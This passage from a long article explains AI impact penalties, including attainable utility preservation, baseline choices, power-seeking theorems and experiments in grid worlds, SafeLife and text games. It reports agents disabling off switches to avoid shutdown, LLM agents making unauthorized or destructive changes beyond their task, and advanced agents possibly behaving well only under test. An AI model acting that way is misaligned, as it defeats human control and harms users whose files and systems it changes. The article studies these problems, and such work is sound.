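R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)].

The agent can learn the auxiliary Q-values without ever pursuing the auxiliary goals. Each time it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it updates its estimate for every goal:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α × [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)].

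The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate from the latest step and the old estimate, and α is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate. Turner and colleagues proved that the auxiliary values, the penalty and the final AUP values all converge under standard assumptions, as long as the scale stays positive.

Suppose the robot with the parcel chooses its route in a single action. One auxiliary goal might reward standing near the door, and the other might reward keeping flowers in the vase. Breaking the vase ruins the flower goal but does not affect the door goal. The detour takes the robot slightly further from the door. The scale is 10 + 6 = 16, and the weight is 1.

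| Action | Door goal | Flower goal | Sum of differences | Penalty | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Take the detour | 9.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.9 | 0.869 |

The robot takes the detour, and would do so at any weight between about 0.29 and 28.8. At lower weights it breaks the vase, and at higher weights it stays where it is.

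The scale makes the choice of units irrelevant only if all the goals change together. Multiplying both auxiliary goals by ten changes nothing, because the penalty and the scale both grow tenfold. If the designers multiply only the door goal by ten, the scale becomes 106. The penalties fall to about 0.057 for breaking the vase and 0.047 for the detour, and the robot breaks the vase. So the designers must give their auxiliary goals comparable ranges, even if the goals are random. Turner and colleagues did this by drawing every reward from the range 0 to 1.

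AUP also differs from relative reachability in penalizing gains as well as losses. Suppose the designers are about to switch an agent off, which would reduce its auxiliary values to zero. If it hides in the factory, its values stay at 10 and 6. A measure that counts only losses gives hiding a penalty of zero, but the sum of absolute differences is 16. The same rule discourages the agent from switching itself off unasked, since losing all its auxiliary values incurs the full penalty of λ. However, according to Krakovna and colleagues, penalizing gains can make it harder for the agent to bring about improvements that people want.

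Later work has kept this structure. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the method from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Choosing a baseline

AUP's third step uses doing nothing as the baseline for comparison, which is one of several options. A bad baseline can make an agent interfere with other people or destroy its own work, whichever impact measure the designers use.

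The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, and this baseline penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for this loss takes the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer, although its only task is to cross the room.

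The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose a vase is on the belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after the rescue, every further step with an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid most of the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

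The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs one penalty for rescuing the vase. From then on, the vase is intact in the baseline too, so breaking it would incur a new penalty.

But comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing has a Q-value of 249, because Q-values are calculated as if the agent acts optimally afterwards, which here means disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although doing so determines whether the agent stays on indefinitely or shuts down.

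The solution is to simulate doing nothing for several steps after each option before comparing the Q-values. The agent is then still on in one simulation and off in the other, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues make the comparison at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later times, giving less weight to more distant ones. Both methods need a model that predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing.

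The stepwise baseline has other faults even with an accurate model. Suppose a robot turns on a tap to fill a bath, which will overflow unless someone turns the tap off. Once the water is running, doing nothing leads to a flood, so the baseline includes the flood. Turning off the tap then counts as impact, so the stepwise baseline discourages offsetting even though people want it here. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a LessWrong post by Krakovna, treats the choice of baseline as a compromise for reasons like this.

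Doing nothing can also be a disastrous default. If an agent driving along a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Spilled coffee makes no difference in a wrecked car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "following the road" as the default, but they say that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task. Handing control to a person might be a more general default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal by Kosoy, who compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a human.

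According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline involves an assumption about how the world comes to suit the correct goal:

| Baseline | Assumption | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world already suits the goal | Blocks changes made by others |
| Inaction | Processes already under way will make it suit the goal | Undoes the agent's own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | People and other processes keep adjusting the world as the agent acts | Misses delayed effects without simulation, and discourages the agent from correcting them |

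### Why random goals might stand in for human ones

Electricity, money, working equipment and staying switched on help with nearly every goal. An action that greatly changes an agent's general abilities will therefore change most of its auxiliary Q-values, even if the designers chose the auxiliary goals at random. The designers don't have to guess which goals matter to people, because the random goals depend on many of the same resources. In small grid-world tests, as few as five random goals were enough.

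Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the idea of general ability precise. They defined an agent's power in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*_R is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get on goal R, starting from state s, and E is the average over a distribution of goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

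Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If an agent is stuck in one state forever, its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

AUP's penalty limits changes in this kind of average. If an action changes the agent's Q-values on n goals, the change in their average cannot be larger than the average of the absolute changes, so a small penalty means the agent's average ability on those goals has changed only a little. However, the penalty can be large even when the average doesn't change. If an action raises one Q-value by 5 and lowers another by 5, the average stays the same, but AUP's sum of absolute changes rises by 10.

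This extra sensitivity is useful. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing losses of *empowerment*, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. They pointed out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase without changing its empowerment. AUP would register the change if some of its auxiliary goals involved sushi or vases.

Random goals protect general ability better than they protect particular objects. Suppose an agent can choose freely among 2,000 states, and breaking a vase leaves it with 1,000. Its power falls only from 2000/2001 to 1000/1001, a loss of about 0.0005. A shutdown that left it stuck in one state would reduce its power to 0.5, a loss about a thousand times as large. This imbalance matters less in a safeguard against catastrophe than in one meant to protect particular objects.

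A harder problem is that the Q-values measure what the *agent* can achieve, while people want to preserve their own abilities. In 2018 Turner proposed using the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, which is reasonable when something breaks or burns, because then nobody can use it. The stand-in fails if a robot locks people out of a room and keeps the key. The robot can still do everything it could before, so its penalty may be close to zero. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies the same limitation in AUP. In its own method, the agent pursues its objective only within a constraint on harm to the people affected.

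Defenders of AUP can reply that shutting people out is usually a way of gaining power, and that AUP penalizes gains in power. The robot gains little by locking one room, but an AI that seized a country's factories would become much better at achieving most goals. Turner has also considered penalizing the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. The defenders' reply depends on whether dangerous agents would seek power.

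### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. By "most goals", they mean most of the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states. They call an action power-seeking if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER than the alternative.

Suppose an agent can end up in room A, in room B or permanently shut down, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers to avoid shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 possible outcomes, it would avoid shutdown under 99.9% of the assignments. The argument requires no survival instinct, because shutdown is a single outcome and staying on leaves many others available.

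One theorem, which applies at every discount factor, covers cases where one action leads to a copy of everything another action offers, plus more. The first action is then optimal for most goals and tends to give the agent more power. But few environments have the exact symmetry this theorem requires. Another theorem covers more environments but applies to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a single "game over" state. Staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so it is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

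The results apply to most goals, not all. They suggest that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, since doing so removes options, but the parcel robot breaks one anyway because its reward depends only on the parcel. Designers also try to write good goals rather than shuffling rewards at random, so the share of all possible goals that favour power may differ from the share among the goals that people actually give to AI systems.

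Seeking more power is not always worthwhile, either. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which it is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so very large gains for a few goals can raise it even if most goals gain nothing.

These theorems all concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the requirement of optimality. It covers *retargetable* decision-makers, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to others by changing a setting, such as the reward function. If many more outcomes require staying on than shutting down, most settings will lead such a system to stay on, even if it chooses imperfectly. The result covers any procedure that makes decisions based on the expected utility of outcomes.

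Neither set of theorems proves that AI systems will take power away from people. Staying alive in *Pac-Man* is power-seeking in the technical sense, but it disempowers nobody. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges for theorems of this kind, including Turner's, and draws lessons for the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

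### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner bridges this gap with an informal conjecture from his essay *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, part of the *Reframing Impact* sequence: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." If this is true, a catastrophic plan will rarely be the best option for an agent that has a wrong goal but no incentive to gain power. Limiting the agent's power could then prevent most catastrophes without any information about human values.

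The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people can still achieve much of what they want in the long run as long as they keep control over the future. The second is that, realistically, an AI would take control from people only to gain power for its own goal. Turner was fairly sure of the second claim, except in the case of "evil" agents that want to harm people as an end in itself.

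To support the first claim, Turner distinguished catastrophes for one particular goal from *objective* catastrophes, which ruin the prospects of agents with many different goals. If an agent values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, one tied shoe is a catastrophe for it and for almost nobody else. An asteroid strike is bad for people, trout and paperclip makers. Turner argued that most human catastrophes are objective. People with energy, resources and time can usually build something they value, even though their values may be complicated. Even a psychological trauma that affected only humans would count as objective, because traumatized people would also be worse at survival and at arbitrary tasks such as building red cubes.

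The conjecture would be false if, for example, people could keep control and still suffer a loss they could never make good. This is hard to show because Turner calls something a catastrophe for people if it destroys their ability to get what they want, which makes the first claim nearly true by definition. One reader objected that this definition concerns loss of control more than how bad the outcome is. An asteroid strike would at least prevent all future torture, the reader argued, whereas an AI that wanted people to suffer could do something far worse. Turner answered that a concept of catastrophe can be useful without being limited to the worst possible outcomes.

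Wrong goals might also cause most of their worst damage without leading an AI to seek power. Turner allowed for exceptions such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. The coding agent that loosened safety thresholds to reduce power outages is a similar case, since it made a catastrophic blackout more likely without taking control from anyone. The conjecture is only about what "tends to" happen, so a few such cases don't refute it. But if wrong goals usually led to disaster this way, the conjecture would be false, and limiting an AI's power would leave most of the danger in place.

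Finally, an agent might be able to gain a lot of power without taking any from people. Turner argued that two agents that both want as much power as possible will eventually compete for the same resources. In a later post, *lower stakes alignment scenario*, he wrote that the danger from power-seeking also depends on the structure of the agent's environment. If the agent could get everything useful to it from places people never needed, a wrong goal might do them little harm. On Earth, though, people and machines need much of the same land, energy and materials.

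The conjecture covers a single capable AI, not the combined effects of many systems from different developers. Turner gave it a 70% chance of being true and, if it is true, an 85% chance that penalizing an agent for changes in its power would prevent catastrophe. Together these give about a 60% chance that both hold. The estimates assume a penalty on power in the intuitive sense, which the AUP formula only approximates.

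## What have experiments with impact penalties shown?

Turner's 60% is a judgement that no experiment has tested directly. Experiments have tested narrower claims, mainly that a penalty built from random goals can prevent side effects nobody listed, and that an agent can still do its task under such a penalty.

### Five small grid worlds

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. In each, the agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it has at most 20 steps. It earns 1 point for completing its task. If it causes a particular side effect, the experimenters deduct 2 points from its recorded performance, but the agent never sees the deduction. Its objective is therefore incomplete in the same way as the parcel robot's.

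They compared AUP with ordinary Q-learning, with relative reachability, and with versions of AUP that changed one design choice:

| World | Side effect to avoid | Methods that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary Q-learning |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth | Ordinary Q-learning |
| Correction | Disabling an off switch | Ordinary Q-learning, relative reachability, and AUP with a starting-state baseline, with a penalty on losses only, or without a model for looking ahead |
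| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Relative reachability, and AUP with an inaction baseline |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with a starting-state baseline |

The full version of AUP passed all five tests. Its 30 auxiliary goals were random reward functions, so its penalty did not refer to crates, people or switches. This supports the value-agnostic part of Turner's claim, though only in worlds with a few dozen states.

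Offset and Interference test for harm that an impact penalty itself can cause. Ordinary Q-learning passes both because it has no penalty to avoid. An impact penalty with the wrong baseline did worse on these tests than no penalty. Sagan described similar backfiring in other safeguards.

The Correction test most resembles the catastrophes that worry Turner. The agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables the off-switch, and two steps are too few to reach its goal. The best result is for it to leave the switch alone and fail at its task. Full AUP did this, but it had a perfect model of the world and simulated nine steps ahead. The version without a model left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1.

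At weights above 1, however, the model-free agent did not reach the goal in any world. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero and incurs the full penalty, equal to the weight λ, so the agent's total for finishing is 1 − λ. That total is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67 but negative at weights above 1. No single weight made the agent both respect the switch and complete its other tasks.

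The same arithmetic limits what these tests show about the other part of Turner's claim, that the safeguard needs no assumptions about the objective. The task was always worth 1 point. Turner and colleagues proved that if designers multiply the task reward by some number, they must multiply the weight by the same number to get the same behaviour. If the task were worth 100 points, a weight of 0.67 would act like a weight of 0.0067 in these tests, and in the Options world small weights let side effects return.

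The results also don't show that random goals work better than counting reachable states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. They expected AUP's advantage to be that it would be easier to scale up.

### One random goal in a larger world

The next test was in SafeLife, an environment that Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) proposed in *SafeLife 1.0* as a benchmark for work on side effects. They thought relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife adapts Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks through a grid with billions of possible states, creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can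 spread a long way.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used four SafeLife tasks. The agent earns reward for keeping grey cells in marked areas in three tasks and for removing red cells in the fourth. The reward ignores green cells, which stand for everything the designers forgot to mention. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one that would have developed without the agent. A perfect score is zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

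With so many states, an agent can't learn Q-values for a goal that gives every state its own random reward. Turner and colleagues generated a single auxiliary goal like this instead:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. A neural network learns to compress each view into one number, which becomes the auxiliary reward.
3. A second network spends a million steps learning the Q-values for that reward.
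4. The agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the number would represent, and nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. The comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone:

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
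|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same as PPO's |

This result is the best evidence that a value-agnostic penalty can work outside toy problems, and it shows that the penalty need not reduce performance much. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve, so a penalty based on almost any one of them can detect the damage. However, between a quarter and three quarters of the side effects remained. That would be a good result for a cleaning robot, but a safeguard against catastrophe should be judged by whether the worst events still happen, which can't be determined from a score that adds up many small disturbances.

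A cruder method, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the red-cell task and the task with extra green cells, but it earned less reward. The comparison favors this method because its penalty is very close to the side-effect score in a static environment. When yellow cells appeared at random, an agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

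Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one. This is harder to explain, and it surprised Turner and colleagues, because more goals ought to make the penalty more reliable. The penalty's weight mattered here too. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings on the easy grey-cell task and reused them on the other three, so the same weight worked reasonably well across similar tasks.

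The main tests used the same eight environments that each agent had trained in. When Turner and colleagues trained agents on more environments, side effects tended to increase, but even the worst AUP settings caused fewer side effects than PPO.

The penalty also does not make training safe. It shapes the agent's final behaviour, and it does not apply for the first 1.1 million steps. An agent learning in the real world could cause damage before it learned to avoid it. Turner and colleagues warned developers not to rely blindly on "even a well-tested side effect penalty".

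### Reviewers' scores in place of Q-values

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argued that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because the measures require an observable state. An agent that sends email and edits files works in a world that no program can fully observe. Nobody has a list of that world's states, and training Q-values for auxiliary goals there would be very difficult.

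William Overman and Mohsen Bayati avoid this problem in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, by having other models score the agent's proposed actions. At each step the agent lists some possible actions and gives each a utility U. One of them is a cautious baseline action, a₀, such as handing the decision to a person. Several reviewing models then score every action, and the penalty has the same form as AUP's:

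Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

qᵢ(a) is reviewer i's score for action a, which replaces the Q-value used in AUP. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a). Suppose an agent playing a game rates stealing a key at 8 and asking for it at 5, and asking is the baseline. If the reviewers' scores for the two actions differ by 6 in total, stealing is worth 8 − 6λ and asking is worth 5, so the agent steals only when λ is below 0.5.

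A designer using AUP has to pick λ in advance, from a range of safe weights that may be narrow or empty. Overman and Bayati adjust it after every step instead:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α).

The loss ℓ is the harm observed on that step, between 0 and 1. The target α is the average harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.10 and η at 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps cancel one harmful one, so the rate of harmful steps settles near one in ten.

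Overman and Bayati proved a limit on the average harm. If the weight starts at zero, then over T steps

average harm ≤ α + (λ̄/η + 1)/T,

where λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. Whenever harm exceeds the target, the weight rises. Once it passes λ̄, the agent takes only baseline actions, which by assumption do no harm, and the weight falls again. The weight can never climb far above λ̄, and this limits the total harm in excess of the target. The proof covers any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

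The second term shrinks slowly. With a target of 10%, λ̄ = 1 and η = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an average of at most 21% after 100 steps and about 11% after 1,000. If reports of harm can arrive up to D steps late, the limit rises by D/T.

The theorem also requires the reviewers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they all give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero, and increasing the penalty's weight cannot prevent the action.

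### Results in the MACHIAVELLI games

The main test with sequences of decisions used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the possible actions for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent lost nothing when every option was bad. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games:

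| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 10% target halved the violations and reduced the reward by about 9%, a drop within the variation between runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the violations by nearly three quarters but also reduced the reward by almost a quarter. The results slightly missed the 5% target in both games, and Overman and Bayati think 100 steps may be too few for such a strict target. In their test on software engineering tasks, weaker reviewers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the chosen rate of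 bad outcomes.

Another experiment compared the adjustable weight with AUP's fixed one. An agent crosses a grid that contains many animals in summer and few in winter. With a fixed weight of 0.2, the agent waited for up to 33 steps at a time in winter, when there was little to harm. With an adjustable weight, it earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed weight, at nearly the same rate of harmful steps (about 23%).

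But the loss in this experiment recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many, so a limit on it restricted how often harm occurred but not how severe it was. In a pair of 70-step trials, the adjustable version did less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and slightly more in total.

### Why this version is a different kind of safeguard

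This method keeps AUP's formula but not its value-agnosticism, which made AUP attractive as a backup for value learning. It uses information about human values at every stage: the five reviewers judge ethics, the baseline action is the one with the fewest ethical violations, and the weight changes in response to violations.

The method is also vulnerable to errors that its models share. In the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rated the actions for usefulness and counted the violations, and the reviewers were models from the same company. If all of these models overlook some kind of harm, the penalty may not reflect it and the weight will not rise. In principle, a designer could replace the ethical reviewers with scores unrelated to ethics, since the formula works with any scores, but someone would still have to decide what counts as harm when adjusting the weight.

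A more basic difficulty is that the weight goes up only after harm has happened. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophic events and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. Under their theorem, if the designers set the target to zero, with λ̄ at 1, η at 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, each event of the worst kind raises the weight by 0.1. The agent could therefore cause ten such events before the weight was high enough to stop it. Designers could start with a very high weight instead, but with a target of zero it would never come down, and the agent would take the baseline action forever. With any higher target, the weight drifts down during a long harmless period until harmful actions may become attractive again. Adjusting the weight in response to harm is reasonable when the harms are small and people can observe and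 repair them, but it doesn't work if the first failure is a catastrophe.

### Side effects in current agents

Most research on side effects in language-model agents measures the problem without testing an impact penalty. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe that reinforcement learning researchers have penalized agents for side effects, while language-model researchers have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation. Their training method labels each tool by whether its effects are destructive. The small models they trained learned to ask before using familiar destructive tools, but this behavior generalized only partly to tools the models had not seen.

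*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the most useful figures for ordinary office work. The researchers tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, they listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program compared this list with what the agent did. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. In another, the agent must answer a customer's email about an outage without changing the related internal ticket.

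The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and 8.4% otherwise, even though the agents had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects visible to people outside the organization.

Task success poorly predicted restraint. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. An instruction to confirm changes first reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in the three models that received it, but also lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. An impact penalty would have to offer a better tradeoff to be worth using here.

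More capable coding agents can still make the same kind of mistake when a task invites it and the instructions don't rule it out. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One task asks for a script that appends one file to another and can be run repeatedly without duplicating the text. An agent prevented duplication by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to touch. On average, the models completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm being tested for. These figures do not show how often agents cause harm in normal use, because Chen and colleagues searched for wordings that led weaker models to do damage and kept the clearest cases.

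Such damage also occurs outside tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files, and 42% of them involved harm beyond the project the agent was working on.

The newest models seem to be better in some respects. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released products, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. But Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company says its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If so, the model already has the relevant information about what people want, and giving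 it more might not prevent the damage. Limiting the actions themselves might, provided that the limit still works when the model's judgement fails.

### The missing experiment

No experiment has tested an impact penalty on an agent able to cause a catastrophe. The worst outcomes in the tests were a disabled switch in a grid world, disturbed patterns of cells, fictional wrongdoing and flawed code in a benchmark. The agents in the grid worlds and SafeLife could not acquire resources on a large scale, mislead their designers or build other systems. These experiments therefore do not test Turner's central prediction that an agent with a wrong objective will leave people in control if it cannot benefit from gaining power.

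Testing a value-agnostic penalty on an advanced agent would be difficult. Osogami points out that nobody can safely test for existential risks in the real world, and that an advanced agent may recognize an artificial environment and behave harmlessly until it leaves. Researchers could still give a capable agent a bad objective in a simulation where seizing power helps achieve that objective, and compare its behaviour with and without the penalty. Failure would be strong evidence against the method, but success would be weaker evidence for it, since the agent might have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

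## Do human values come back in through the definition of impact?

In the grid worlds where random goals worked, a state recorded only a few things, such as the positions of the agent, a crate and a person. The designers had already left out the air, the dust and the temperature of the floor. Those choices required some idea of what matters to people, though no theory of ethics. Turner's claim that a safeguard can work without information about human values is most open to attack on this point, because somebody has to decide what an impact measure will count.

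### Irrelevant detail

In environments more realistic than a grid world, most of the changes an agent makes don't matter to anyone. Its motors warm the room, and every movement rearranges the air. Krakovna has put this first among the problems facing impact measures, because most random goals there would reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

Suppose a goal gives each complete arrangement of a room, including the air, an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The parcel robot can't control the air, but everything it does leaves the air arranged differently. Whether it steps around the vase or through it, it enters a state whose reward is unrelated to the reward for standing still, and two such random numbers differ by 1/3 on average. Over many such goals, both routes incur the same penalty, so no weight on the penalty makes the robot take the detour.

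Daniel Filan included a large-scale version of this problem in *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, a collection of situations for checking proposed measures. A system has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, run the cooling normally, or bring on an ice age, which would cool the building more efficiently. Because the weather is chaotic, normal cooling and the ice age both move nearly every air molecule on Earth, and by about the same amount. A measure that counts displaced molecules therefore permits both or neither. One of Filan's suggestions is to track averages over whole regions instead of individual molecules, so that the measure would register the ice age.

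Averages need no information about values, but they can miss harmful changes. A little poison gas barely changes the average properties of the air in a room, and an agent that perceived only what people perceive might miss it too. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna proposed describing the world as coarsely as possible while still capturing every difference that people care about. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can leave out the exact positions of the molecules in the vase. This rule refers directly to human preferences. Krakovna hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features, such as objects and their colours, while training on tasks that people set, and that designers could then use those features to define impact.

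Turner replies that AUP tracks changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals, not changes in the air. In a realistic setting, those goals concern what the agent's sensors detect. Rearranging distant stars would be an enormous physical change, but it would incur no penalty if it didn't affect the agent's abilities. The SafeLife agent worked roughly this way, with a goal that a neural network derived from the agent's view of the grid. However, that view contained little besides cells and their colours. A camera in a real room also records shadows, reflections and dust, and the designers would have to make sure that the auxiliary goals weren't mostly about those.

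### Butterfly effects

A coarser description does not remove effects that start small and grow. Someone who takes a different route to work meets different people, and eventually different children are born. Any description that records who exists will include this change, so if we take the definition literally, no action has a low impact. People deal with this by holding each other responsible only for effects they could have predicted. Armstrong and Levinstein treated the voter whose breakfast decided an election in much the same way.

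An exemption for butterfly effects could be dangerous if the agent can predict more than people can. In another of Filan's tests, cooling the data centre causes hurricanes in some places and prevents them in others. The system can cool the building normally, with storms that happen to hit uninhabited land. Or it can steer the same number of storms into industrial countries, which would cut their emissions and make the building easier to cool. A measure that exempted all effects that occur through the weather would allow the attack.

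In the comments on Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019), Donald Hobson suggested a rule that closes this gap without mentioning values. Under the rule, the agent must not *knowingly* affect large amounts of energy. Suppose a city has a 2% chance of a hurricane this year. Normal cooling leaves the agent's estimate at 2%, because the cooling is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. If the agent works out how to steer the storm and the estimate rises to 90%, the change counts as a knowing effect. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities would give the same result.

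The drawback is that more ordinary actions count as impact as the agent gets better at prediction. If it can foresee how a breakfast will affect a vote, for example, it has to treat serving that breakfast as a political act. Filan thinks this may be right. In his version of the example, the voter would have eaten apricots without the AI but would prefer biscuits, and eating biscuits would change the result of the election. Armstrong and Levinstein would let the AI serve the biscuits. Filan is less sure, because an agent free to decide many closely balanced outcomes could steer important features of the world.

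Krakovna has suggested measuring impact with a deliberately weak model of the world, which would make the agent less useful. On AXRP, she also raised the idea of rewarding agents for behaving in ways people can understand, though she did not know whether it would work. For example, an agent that served apricots for breakfast to influence an election would have trouble explaining why it chose them.

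Turner thinks this problem is specific to measures of effects on the world, since an agent that monitors only its own abilities doesn't have to decide which storms it caused. Steering hurricanes into industrial countries would probably still change the agent's abilities, by destroying power stations and factories that are useful for many goals. Butterfly effects therefore make a useful measure harder to build, but they don't force designers to include human values in it.

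### The bucket of water

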